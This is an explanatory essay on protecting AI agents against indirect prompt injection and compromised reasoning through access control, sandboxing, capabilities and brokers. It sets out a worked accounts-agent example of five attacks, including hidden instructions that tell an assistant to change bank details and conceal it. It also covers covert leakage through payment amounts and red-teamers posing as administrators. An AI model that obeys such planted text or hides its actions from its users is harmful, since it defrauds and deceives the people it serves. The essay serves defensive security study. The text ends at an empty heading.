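# Whether access control and sandboxing can protect AI agents whose reasoning has been compromised

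## What an agent is permitted to do, and how it can be deceived

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a web search, an email account or a payment system, and reading the results. It needs permissions to be useful, and the people who deploy it grant them much as they would to a new employee or an ordinary program. The agent also reads text written by strangers. A stranger who words that text well enough may get the agent to use its permissions for the stranger's purposes instead of its owner's, without having to steal a password or exploit a flaw in the software.

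Access control and sandboxing are long-established ways to limit the damage a program can do. Access control sets which resources a program may use and what it may do with them. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the program can reach. Researchers disagree about how much either one protects when an attacker deceives an agent into serving the attacker's goals using only the permissions it already has.

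### The agent loop

The word "agent" had no settled meaning for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) recalls collecting 211 definitions from readers before he began defining an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, and converts the tokens the model produces back into text. The result is either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request with named arguments that software carries out. After a tool call, the software appends the tool's output to the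 prompt and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another call, which may take hundreds of calls.

The model itself never sends an email or moves money. It emits a request that other software acts on, so a designer can put a check between the two. The loop is still vulnerable because the model's context, meaning all the text it has when it chooses its next step, is a single sequence, and a stranger's email enters that sequence alongside the owner's instructions. Codex labels each item with a role to mark how much weight it should carry, from "system" at the top through "developer" and "user" to "assistant". But the model learned to apply these weights in training, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

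Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which parts are instructions and which are data. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they did SQL injection, and should plan for some attacks to succeed.

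### Indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can manipulate a system built on a language model without having any access to it, by putting instructions into content that the system will later retrieve. Early work on attacks against language models had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues named the new attack indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, invisible text on a web page altered the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open. They also listed email as a delivery route, since an assistant that sorts the inbox will read whatever anyone sends. The consequences they foresaw included stolen data and false summaries of documents or of other people's emails.

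Models have since had a good deal of training against such attacks but are still not immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families, and succeeded 8,648 times. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final message also gave the user no sign that anything had happened. The harmful actions resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent emails marked an email about a critical contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

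Those rates probably overstate what an outsider could manage with a single message. Contestants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke, and Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an attacker who fails can easily send another email, and criminals have begun to attempt such attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails that target the human reader and also contain hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant.

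*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent would be crippled if it ignored every instruction that did not come from its owner. Agents learn how to use a tool from its documentation, and they often discover what a task involves only by reading the material it concerns. For example, an agent that pays invoices has to act on instructions from outsiders, such as "Please pay $840 by 30 June, quoting reference 2207."

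An agent's reasoning is compromised when the model's choices serve an attacker or a wrong goal. The cause is either manipulated context or a problem in the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. An attacker may have tampered with the weights, or training may have accidentally produced bad ones.

### Permissions, and the limits of a checkpoint

The standard advice for any program that might misbehave is least privilege, which means giving it only the permissions its task needs. The aim is to limit the blast radius, the most damage a compromised component can do with its access. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries apply this advice to agents and illustrate it with a procurement agent. A firm gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that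 access. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to gain all the agent's permissions, including those for changing contracts and approving payments. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action in them. The agencies recommend strict least privilege, isolation, and keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably rules out paying bills.

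Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs, because the task may not exist until a user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on one numbered issue in a software project, which requires write access to one comment box and nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its context may contain text from strangers.

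Similarly, readers learn little from hearing that an agent "runs in a sandbox" unless they also know which of its tools the sandbox covers. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects from outside servers run without it and must supply their own safeguards.

Even a sandbox with no gaps leaves a further decision to make. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, a design for a monitor at the edge of an agent's isolated machine, separate two properties that people often run together. Confinement is the guarantee that every effect of the agent on the outside passes a checkpoint it cannot avoid. Authorisation is the decision whether a particular effect should go through. Their monitor offers three guarantees of confinement:

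- every effect passes the monitor;
- no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it;
- an effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees hold even if the agent is entirely hostile, provided that the isolation holds and the agent has no other channel to the outside. Hempel and colleagues promise much less for authorisation. Isolation forces everything the agent sends out to go through the monitor, but it does not help the monitor decide what to allow. A correct decision depends on where the data came from and what the user wanted, and the monitor has only imperfect evidence of either. Hempel and colleagues therefore test how often it decides well and do not claim to prove its decisions correct.

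### An accounts agent and five attacks on it

Suppose a firm's accounts department uses an agent to read emails from suppliers, look up ledger entries, pay invoices and write a weekly report for a manager. The agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to $2,000 per invoice and ten invoices a day. The payment software enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model outputs. If the limits were only written in the prompt, the model could fail to follow them.

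The approved list is an ordinary precaution that predates AI. Accountants interviewed for the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* advise firms to keep the list small and confirm that a supplier is real before adding it. The job is also narrow and known in advance, so it suits least privilege well. Counting payments alone, the blast radius is ten times $2,000, or $20,000 a day.

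An attacker who can get text in front of this agent might try any of the following.

1. Delete files. The attacker sends an attachment with instructions to run code that erases files on the host, the computer on which the agent runs. Paying invoices takes no such code, but general-purpose agent software may come with a command tool, as Codex does, and the firm may have left it switched on.

2. Send out the ledger. The attacker poses as an auditor and asks for a copy of the ledger at an address outside the firm.

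3. Substitute an account. The attacker poses as an approved supplier and supplies new bank details, so that payment for a genuine invoice goes to the attacker. In Klerk.ru's *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ*, a post on a Russian site for accountants, the author imagines the trick in white text on a white background at the foot of a supplier's email. The hidden lines ask the assistant to update the supplier's record, prepare the payment and not tell the accountant.

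4. Inflate an invoice. Here the attacker is an approved supplier. It delivers goods worth $1,100 and bills $1,900, with a covering note about a price rise to which nobody at the firm agreed.

5. Slant the report. A supplier that wants more business fills its emails with material that leads the agent to overrate it in the weekly report and to play down a better rival. The manager relies on the report and gives the contract to the wrong supplier.

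The agent's job never requires deleting files, sending the ledger outside the firm or paying into an unknown account, so someone at the firm could write a rule against each action without having seen the email that will carry the attack. Those rules might not stop a capable attacker.

The inflated invoice and the slanted report are different because the agent uses only the tools and permissions it is meant to use. It pays an approved supplier less than $2,000, or it writes to the manager. The firm could not forbid all such payments or reports without giving up the agent's work. The problem is the price of particular goods or the balance of a few paragraphs. The slanted report is a further difficulty because it does damage through a human reader. Hempel and colleagues explicitly exclude harm done by an agent's response text alone from the scope of their monitor.

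An agent whose reasoning has been compromised can do harm with its legitimate permissions. How much of that harm can access control and sandboxing prevent, and what could prevent the rest? Researchers and security agencies have given four answers, which overlap in places.

One approach is to assume that an attacker already controls the model and to contain it with fixed limits outside it. David C leans this way when he asks for safeguards that do not depend on a language model. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that an agent can cause harm without exceeding its permissions. They hold that a secure agent also needs judgement integrity, meaning that irrelevant manipulative content added to what it reads does not change its decisions. Systems such as CaMeL, which derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, are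 designed to control which data may influence which action. Hempel and colleagues would judge doubtful actions one at a time, using a written policy for the clear cases and having a language model or a human reviewer decide the others before they take effect.

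## What classical security models assume about the program they guard

All four answers draw on computer security models that researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s, when many people shared one large computer and no program could be persuaded to change its behavior. Each model guarantees something about a program only if certain assumptions hold, for example that someone has written the right list of permissions or that an expert has checked the code. An AI agent satisfies only some of these assumptions.

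### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at the same time. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders away from the machine. The panel report *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the harder problem of a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run any program he likes. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user running it may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and entries such as "read" or "write".

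The mechanism that checks access must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson used these requirements to show what was wrong with a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when working on a program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, too many to verify.

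A reference monitor does not rely on the program it guards to behave well. The panel assumed that the program might be hostile, so the guarantee extends to an agent whose reasoning an attacker has captured. The payment software that enforces the accounts agent's approved list and limits can serve as such a monitor, provided the agent has no other way to move money. The language model cannot serve as one, because strangers influence it through the text it reads and nobody knows how to analyse its weights completely.

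The guarantee covers only rules that can be written into the list. The monitor stops Anderson's malicious user because he wants something that an outside authority never put on his list. When the accounts agent pays $1,900 for goods worth $1,100, the payer, the supplier and the amount are all on the list, so the monitor allows the payment. The panel also assumed that the system had positively identified every user. The firm's payment software can identify the agent with certainty but cannot determine whose wishes the agent is carrying out.

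### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The program may do its job and also pass the data to its owner. Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program so that it could transmit information only to its caller. Hempel and colleagues use "confinement" more broadly, to mean control over every outside effect, including leaks.

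Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. Others use channels not designed for communication. A program can slow the machine down and speed it up in a pattern that another program observes. It can also hide information in an output it is allowed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for the program's services, since the owner has to receive a copy.

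The accounts agent's payments are a channel of the same kind. Suppose the firm blocks all email to outsiders, but a dishonest approved supplier has deceived the agent into leaking the ledger through the amounts it pays. Each payment can be any of 200,000 amounts from one cent to $2,000, so it can convey log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. Ten payments a day can convey about 176 bits, or 22 bytes. That would be enough to reveal a few of a rival's prices, but leaking the whole ledger would take a very long time. A free-text reference field on each payment would carry far more.

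Lampson's remedy was masking, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines what goes into the channel. He noted that this sounds absurd for a bill but is how purchase orders work, since the vendor publishes its terms and the customer computes the price in advance. If a purchase order fixes each amount before the agent opens the invoice, the amount can no longer carry a message. He also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, which rules out an agent that saves notes from one day to the next.

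He set aside the danger that a program that leaks nothing "may not perform as advertised", for which he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. The customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence on which to base a claim. An overpaid invoice leaves such evidence in the ledger, but a slanted report leaves much less, because the manager sees only a plausible comparison of suppliers and would have to redo the work to discover the slant.

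### Least privilege and Bernstein's objection

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles because no one knew how to build a system without flaws. They meant the principles to make flaws fewer and less serious, and offered them as warnings, not absolute rules. One of the eight is least privilege, and they described its main benefit as limiting the damage from an accident or error.

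Some of the other principles apply to agents just as directly. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks something legitimate, which people notice, whereas they may never notice a mistake in a list of forbidden actions, because it lets something through. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise what they protect. The accounts firm could apply this by having a buyer confirm any payment above, say, $1,000, though this adds little protection if the buyer relies on the same deceptive email as the agent.

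Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". Bernstein wrote qmail, a program that delivers email, and nobody had claimed the cash reward he had offered since 1997 for finding a security hole in it. He had divided qmail into processes with limited rights and had once advertised this as a protection, but he later concluded that it had not helped at all. An attacker who took over the process that sends outgoing mail could steal or corrupt all of that mail without any further rights. Bernstein thought qmail had stayed secure because it contained very few bugs.

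His main example was the "DNS helper" in the Netscape browser, a small program that looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined it so that it could not touch the user's disk. A bug then turned up in the code it used for lookups. An attacker who exploited the bug could give the browser false addresses and so take over the user's connections to websites. The confinement did not prevent this, because giving out addresses was the helper's job. The bug needed fixing just as much as it would have without the confinement.

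Bernstein proposed three better uses of effort: reducing the number of bugs per line of code, the amount of code, and the amount of trusted code. By trusted code he meant any code that could violate the user's security requirements if it misbehaved. His example was a program that converts a JPEG image into a bitmap. If the program can only read one image and write one bitmap, an attacker who takes complete control of it can only choose the bitmap. The attacker could already do that by sending a different image, so the program's bugs no longer matter for security.

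This test is more demanding than least privilege because it depends on what an attacker gains by taking over the program. The image converter passes because it handles data from a single source. The DNS helper fails because it handles data from many sources and, once captured, can use data from one to alter data from the others. Bernstein argued that an operating system's protection becomes meaningless once a single program handles data from more than one source. An agent's context is an extreme case, with emails from rival suppliers and the manager's instructions in one sequence of text.

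The usual reply to Bernstein is that limiting the damage is worthwhile even if the bug remains. *Qmail retrospective* (2025), a programmer's blog post on Bernstein's paper, grants that the bug still needs fixing but contrasts an attacker who crashes an online shop with one who steals its customers' names, addresses and card details. Developers have also continued to split programs into parts with different privileges, as in the remote-login program OpenSSH.

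This reply to Bernstein is stronger for agents, because nobody knows how to fix the fault. Bernstein could find a bug in qmail, correct it and add a test. Nobody can identify the weights that make a model persuadable, and some attacks succeeded against even the most resistant model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. A daily limit of $20,000 stops a deceived accounts agent from emptying the firm's account in one day, though it does not make the agent harder to deceive. Bernstein's objection still holds only where, as with the DNS helper, the program can do the harm through the job it is allowed to do. Reducing the accounts agent's other permissions does not stop it from paying an inflated invoice.

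### Labels that travel with the data

The models so far control who may open a file, but they offer less control once a program has opened it. Saltzer and Schroeder described a more ambitious protection as "putting strings on information". For example, a tax adviser may use a client's income figures but may not pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. In 1975 few computer systems attempted this. One of them, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything that went into a file and automatically gave the output the highest classification among its inputs.

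Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, put the idea in general form. Every piece of data has a security class, and a → b means that information of class a may flow into a place of class b. A result computed from data of classes a and b has class a ⊕ b, so a program may store it in a place of class c only if a ⊕ b → c. Denning showed that, under a few natural assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least class above them both, and a ⊕ b is that least class.

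In the accounts example, let each class be the set of sources that the data came from: A for supplier A's confidential terms, B for supplier B's, and L for the ledger. Combining two classes means taking their union, and information may flow from one set to any set that contains it. A message to supplier A may contain only material whose label is {A} or the empty set. After the agent reads supplier A's email and the ledger, its context has the label {A, L}. The false auditor's request fails because an address outside the firm may not receive anything whose label includes L.

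But supplier A can no longer receive even a note saying that its invoice has arrived. Denning's model works better for ordinary programs because someone who reads the code can see which outputs depend on the ledger. They can also see indirect dependence, as when a program replies "yes" only if a balance exceeds $10,000 and so reveals something about the balance without copying it. A language model's output may depend on any part of its context, and reading the code doesn't show which part mattered. The safe course is to give every output the label of everything the agent has read, and after a morning's work that label covers nearly all the firm's data.

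Denning's classes are most familiar as a way to keep secrets in. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, used levels to keep bad influence out. Each program and each piece of data has an integrity level, which reflects how far people can rely on it. Among the policies that Biba set out is the low-water-mark rule. When a program reads something, its level becomes the lower of its current level and the level of what it read:

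new level = min(current level, level of the data read).

The program may then modify only things at or below its new level.

Suppose the firm gives level 3 to its payment system and ledger, level 2 to the weekly report, and level 1 to anything that arrives from outside. The agent starts the day at level 3.

| Step | Level of what it reads | Agent's level afterwards | May it pay an invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
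| Start of the day | – | 3 | Yes |
| Looks up a ledger entry | 3 | min(3, 3) = 3 | Yes |
| Opens a supplier's email | 1 | min(3, 1) = 1 | No |
| Looks up the ledger again | 3 | min(1, 3) = 1 | No |

After reading one supplier email, the agent may no longer pay anyone or write the weekly report, which is at level 2, and reading reliable data again does not restore its level. The rule therefore stops the substituted account, the inflated invoice and the slanted report by preventing all payments and reports that follow an outside email. The agent could still pay before opening its mail, but it would not yet know what it owes. The rule would not stop the agent from emailing the ledger out of the firm, because the outgoing mailbox is at level 1 and a program at level 1 may write to it. To prevent that as well, the firm needs labels for secrecy in addition to integrity.

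Biba's rule assumes that a program that reads unreliable data may become as unreliable as the data. This is too pessimistic for most programs. A payroll program that reads a wrong number produces a wrong total, but it still runs the same instructions. The assumption is fairly accurate for an agent, since an email it reads may change anything it does next. Biba also described a laxer "ring policy," under which a program may read anything without losing its integrity level and must decide for itself which data to trust. The accounts agent works under roughly that policy when the firm relies on permissions alone.

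Any practical system must fall between these extremes and let someone decide that a particular piece of outside data is good enough for a particular use. Security researchers call this endorsement. CaMeL and FIDES, two recent designs for agents, build on this line of work.

### Well-formed transactions and separation of duty

Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy, and that accountants had worked out the right controls long before computers. They built a model on two of these controls.

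One control is the well-formed transaction, which lets people change the firm's important records only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent. Double-entry bookkeeping, for example, does this by matching every debit with a credit. Outside data can be endorsed for entry into the records only by a procedure that an expert has certified to either turn any possible input into a valid record or reject it.

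The other control is separation of duty, which Clark and Wilson illustrate with the payment of an invoice. They divide a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. Payment should go ahead only when the other steps have been properly completed. A person who can take all four steps can pay an invented company for goods that never arrive, and the books will still balance. Giving each step to a different person ensures that the books match reality unless those people conspire.

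Clark and Wilson's model gives no assurance if the accounts agent is itself the procedure that turns emails into payments, because no expert can certify a language model for every email that someone might write. The agent fits much better as one of the users, whom Clark and Wilson never assumed to be honest. It would read the invoice and ask an ordinary program to pay. That program would compare the invoice with the buyer's order and the warehouse's delivery record, neither of which the agent can alter. If the invoice were for $1,900 and the order for $1,100, the program would hold the payment for a person to review.

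This protection requires someone else to enter an order with a price first, and it also holds up genuine price rises. Separation of duty assumes that several people are less likely to go wrong together than one person alone. That may not hold for four agents built on the same model, because an email that deceives one may well deceive the others. Neither control helps much with the weekly report. A procedure can confirm that the report's delivery figures match the records, but Clark and Wilson's model contains no test for whether a paragraph treats a supplier fairly.

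### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. Because users had no right to write in that directory, the company gave the compiler a special licence to do so.

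SYSX also contained BILL, the file of customers' billing information. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed the request. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

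Every check had worked as its designers intended. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found fault with each. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code for the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the company granted the licence for a different purpose.

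Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote the statistics under the authority of its licence and the debugging output under the user's authority, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to apply. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program "switch hats" between the two. They soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities, and that files were not the only things that needed protection.

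Hardy became convinced that capabilities were the remedy. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. A single capability both identifies the object and confers the right to use it. Under this scheme, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and a user who wants debugging output must supply one for the output file. A user without the right to write to BILL has no such capability, and typing the file's name does not help because the compiler no longer opens files by name.

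Capabilities would handle the substituted account in the same way. The firm could give the agent one capability for each approved supplier, with the bank account fixed inside it. An account number in an email would then confer no right to pay anyone, and the agent could not turn it into a capability even if it fully believed the email.

The inflated invoice differs from the case of Hardy's compiler. The compiler already had the right goal, which was to write statistics with its own authority and debugging output with the user's, and capabilities gave it a way to specify which authority to use. The dishonest supplier changes the agent's goal. The agent selects the capability for the correct supplier, uses it as the firm meant it to be used, and pays $1,900 because a covering note convinced it that the price had gone up. Capabilities don't protect against this kind of persuasion, because the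 agent still uses the correct capability.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection also exploits a deputy with more authority than the person it serves. A web application can read a whole database, while a visitor may be allowed to see only one record. Suppose the application builds its query by placing the visitor's text between quotation marks, as in `WHERE name = 'Smith'`. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition is now true of every record, so the database returns them all.

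Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection because SQL has a grammar. The database analyses the structure of the query, with an empty slot for the visitor's name, before it inserts the visitor's text. Quotation marks in the text then can't change that structure.

Bernstein described the same kind of fault in a Unix program that logs messages. The program passed each message to a function that treated percent signs as formatting instructions, so whoever wrote a message could give the function instructions. The fix was to pass the function a fixed instruction to print plain text and to pass the message separately. Bernstein concluded that programs in general should avoid interfaces that convert structured data into a line of commands and back, because programmers so often get the conversion wrong.

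An agent cannot avoid such an interface, because the firm uses it to read unstructured text. English has no syntax that forces a reader to treat a passage as data rather than instructions. The firm can put an email between markers and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them, but the markers and the warning are also text, and the model may not follow the warning.

Perfectly separating instructions from data would solve only part of the problem. The visitor's text in a database search should never influence which command runs, but the supplier's email should influence whether the accounts office's agent pays, how much and when. Even if the agent treated a payment request only as information about a debt, it would still have to decide whether to act on it.

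Grammar does help later, when the model's output becomes a tool call with named arguments. Payment software that expects a supplier, an amount and a reference can treat each as a value, so text that the agent copies into the reference field cannot change who receives the money. But the dishonest supplier doesn't need to break out of a field, because $1,900 is a valid amount and the software has no grammatical reason to reject it.

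## The case for containing a model that is assumed to be compromised

Security engineers who expect an attacker to eventually control the model want protection to come from limits that no input to the model can change. They build what Anderson called a reference monitor around the agent and leave the agent itself unverified.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on September 2026 guidance whose lead authors are Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Their rule is that "the model is never the control". Suppose a company's prompt tells an agent to show each user only the records that user may see. Anyone who talks the agent out of that instruction gets the other records too. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend that ordinary software filter the records by the user's permissions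 before they reach the model's context, so the agent has no other records to reveal.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls for a "security box" outside the agent's loop, because a model cannot reliably enforce a boundary. The box confines the agent with deterministic rules, so the same request always gets the same answer.

The experience of the chipmaker NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, supports this. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes the team's six months of testing agents. The protection the testers met most often was a prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the inputs or outputs. They often got past such defences by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the agent. These are testers' accounts of their own successes, so they don't measure how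 often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

Even a low success rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. If attempts were independent, at least one of 500 malicious emails would succeed with probability 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. If the success rate were a tenth as high, the probability would still be about 22%. Real attempts are not independent, but a firm that receives thousands of emails can't count on the model resisting every attack.

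### Limits that the operating system enforces

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to read a disk or send a network message. A sandbox at this level gives the kernel a list of the operations the program may perform, and the kernel applies the same list to every program that the first one starts.

A check on named tools happens earlier, when the agent's software compares the requested tool or command with a list and allows or refuses it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why this is insufficient for agents that write code. Once an approved command starts another program, the agent's software cannot see or control what that program does. Many routine commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, execute whatever code is in the project, and the agent may have just written that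 code.

Suppose the firm lets its accounts agent run short Python scripts to add up columns of figures, and a malicious attachment causes the agent to write a script that erases files. A check on tool names would let the script run, because the firm allows the agent to use Python. The script can erase files only through the kernel, and in a sandbox the kernel blocks the deletion of any file outside the permitted folder, even if nobody has recognised the script as harmful.

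In a kernel sandbox, the contained program uses the same kernel as the rest of the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let the program out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes it as the strongest separation available for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and AWS runs customers' agents in small virtual machines for this reason. However, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains that the developers of the code editor Cursor rejected virtual machines on Apple computers because they started too slowly and used too much memory.

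### Closing the ways out

NVIDIA's red team treats three limits as mandatory for coding agents: no network connections except to approved places, no writing outside the workspace (the folder that holds the task's files), and no writing to configuration files anywhere.

The network limit prevents stolen data from leaving and denies the attacker a direct connection to the machine. NVIDIA's testers found that where a firm enforced this limit well, they had to carry out the whole attack by prompting the agent. Their attacks became slower and less reliable, partly because the agent sometimes began to refuse. A model's resistance to manipulation therefore helps more when the agent is well contained.

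The limits on writing files are meant to stop an agent from setting up code that runs after it has finished. Computers run some files automatically outside the agent's sandbox, for example when a person opens a terminal. Coding agents also read configuration files that can contain commands to run at set moments. An agent that can change such files can arrange for code to run later with a person's full access. NVIDIA would let a user approve some other writes outside the workspace, but never a change by the agent to its own configuration, which the user has to make by hand.

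Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that file and network limits work only when used together. Without a network limit, a compromised agent can send out any secret it can read, and without a file limit, it can alter the system to regain network access.

Even together, the two limits don't protect passwords and keys that the agent can read. NVIDIA's testers could not always open a connection out of an agent's environment, but they could often get the agent to reveal its credentials in the chat window. The remedy is to let the agent use a credential without holding it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that receives the agent's request, adds the credential and forwards the request only to approved destinations.

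When an agent must hold a credential, NVIDIA recommends a token that grants few permissions, expires soon and stops working when the task ends. A thief who copied the accounts agent's token on Monday could not use it on Tuesday. But short-lived tokens do not stop an attacker who deceives the agent while its token is valid. AWS's *Agentic security* also recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that investigators can trace who authorised an action.

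Rittenhouse and Johnson think the most important control is to refuse every tool call that no rule permits, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to tools. They also want a policy engine that examines each call, backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach, and an automatic cut-off that suspends an agent when it crosses a threshold. They advise against combining sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication in one agent.

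### Binding a permission to an object

Deployed sandboxes and allowlists have failed repeatedly. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many of the failures disclosed in 2025 and 2026 to one flaw, in which a check approves a name, such as a file path, and a later step acts on a different object. For example, a path may be a link to a file elsewhere, so the user approves a change to one file and the agent changes another.

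The accounts agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the payment software checks that "Harbour Paper" is on the approved list, then pays the account number in Harbour Paper's record, which the agent can edit. The agent could replace that number with a stranger's, and the payment would still pass the check. Hardy proposed fixing this kind of fault by replacing names with capabilities. Commey keeps the names, because models produce them and people can read them, but has software find the object each name refers to before deciding whether to allow the action.

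Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), assumes that the attacker controls the model, the software around it and any code it writes. The agent runs in a kernel sandbox and can't open even the files in its own workspace. It can only send signed requests to a broker outside the sandbox. The broker works out which file, program or network address a request would actually affect and applies the policy to that object. It allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. When the broker carries out a request, it checks again that it has reached the same object. A person's approval covers one request on one object, works once and expires after ten minutes. The broker runs programs in a second sandbox, which it generates from the same policy.

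Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against this system and against simpler ones.

| Protection | Succeeded | Held for a person | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| List of allowed tools, with a sandbox around commands | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| ZTAC's broker, with no sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 | 49 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 58 |

Commey modelled the command sandbox on those in current products. It stopped few attacks because the agent process ran outside it, commands could read files anywhere, and files left in the workspace could do damage later, when a developer's tools used them. The broker without a sandbox failed in all ten attacks in which the agent bypassed it, which supports Anderson's requirement that the monitor run on every access. Both attacks that defeated full ZTAC disguised a secret in traffic to an address that the policy allows.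 Commey excludes this kind of leak from the system's guarantee.

The 14 attacks held for human approval count as contained because nobody approved them. Commey found that removing the approval step let 18 attacks succeed, more than removing any other defence did. ZTAC's protection therefore depends partly on a human reviewer. An attacker who cannot get past the kernel may still describe a harmful request in a way that persuades the reviewer to approve it, a case Commey explicitly sets aside.

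The results also come from a test suite that the system's designer wrote. While building the suite and reviewing the code, Commey found and fixed eight flaws in ZTAC. Seven of them confused names with objects, the kind of error ZTAC was meant to prevent. Outside attackers might find more flaws. A person can read all of the roughly 3,200 lines of trusted code in the broker and its companion programs, but their guarantees also depend on the operating system's kernel, which is far larger.

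ZTAC slows work only slightly, since a request that does nothing takes about 4 milliseconds. It reduces usefulness more. The system completed 43 of 46 harmless single operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven longer workflows. So far it runs only on Apple's macOS.

### What coding agents ship with

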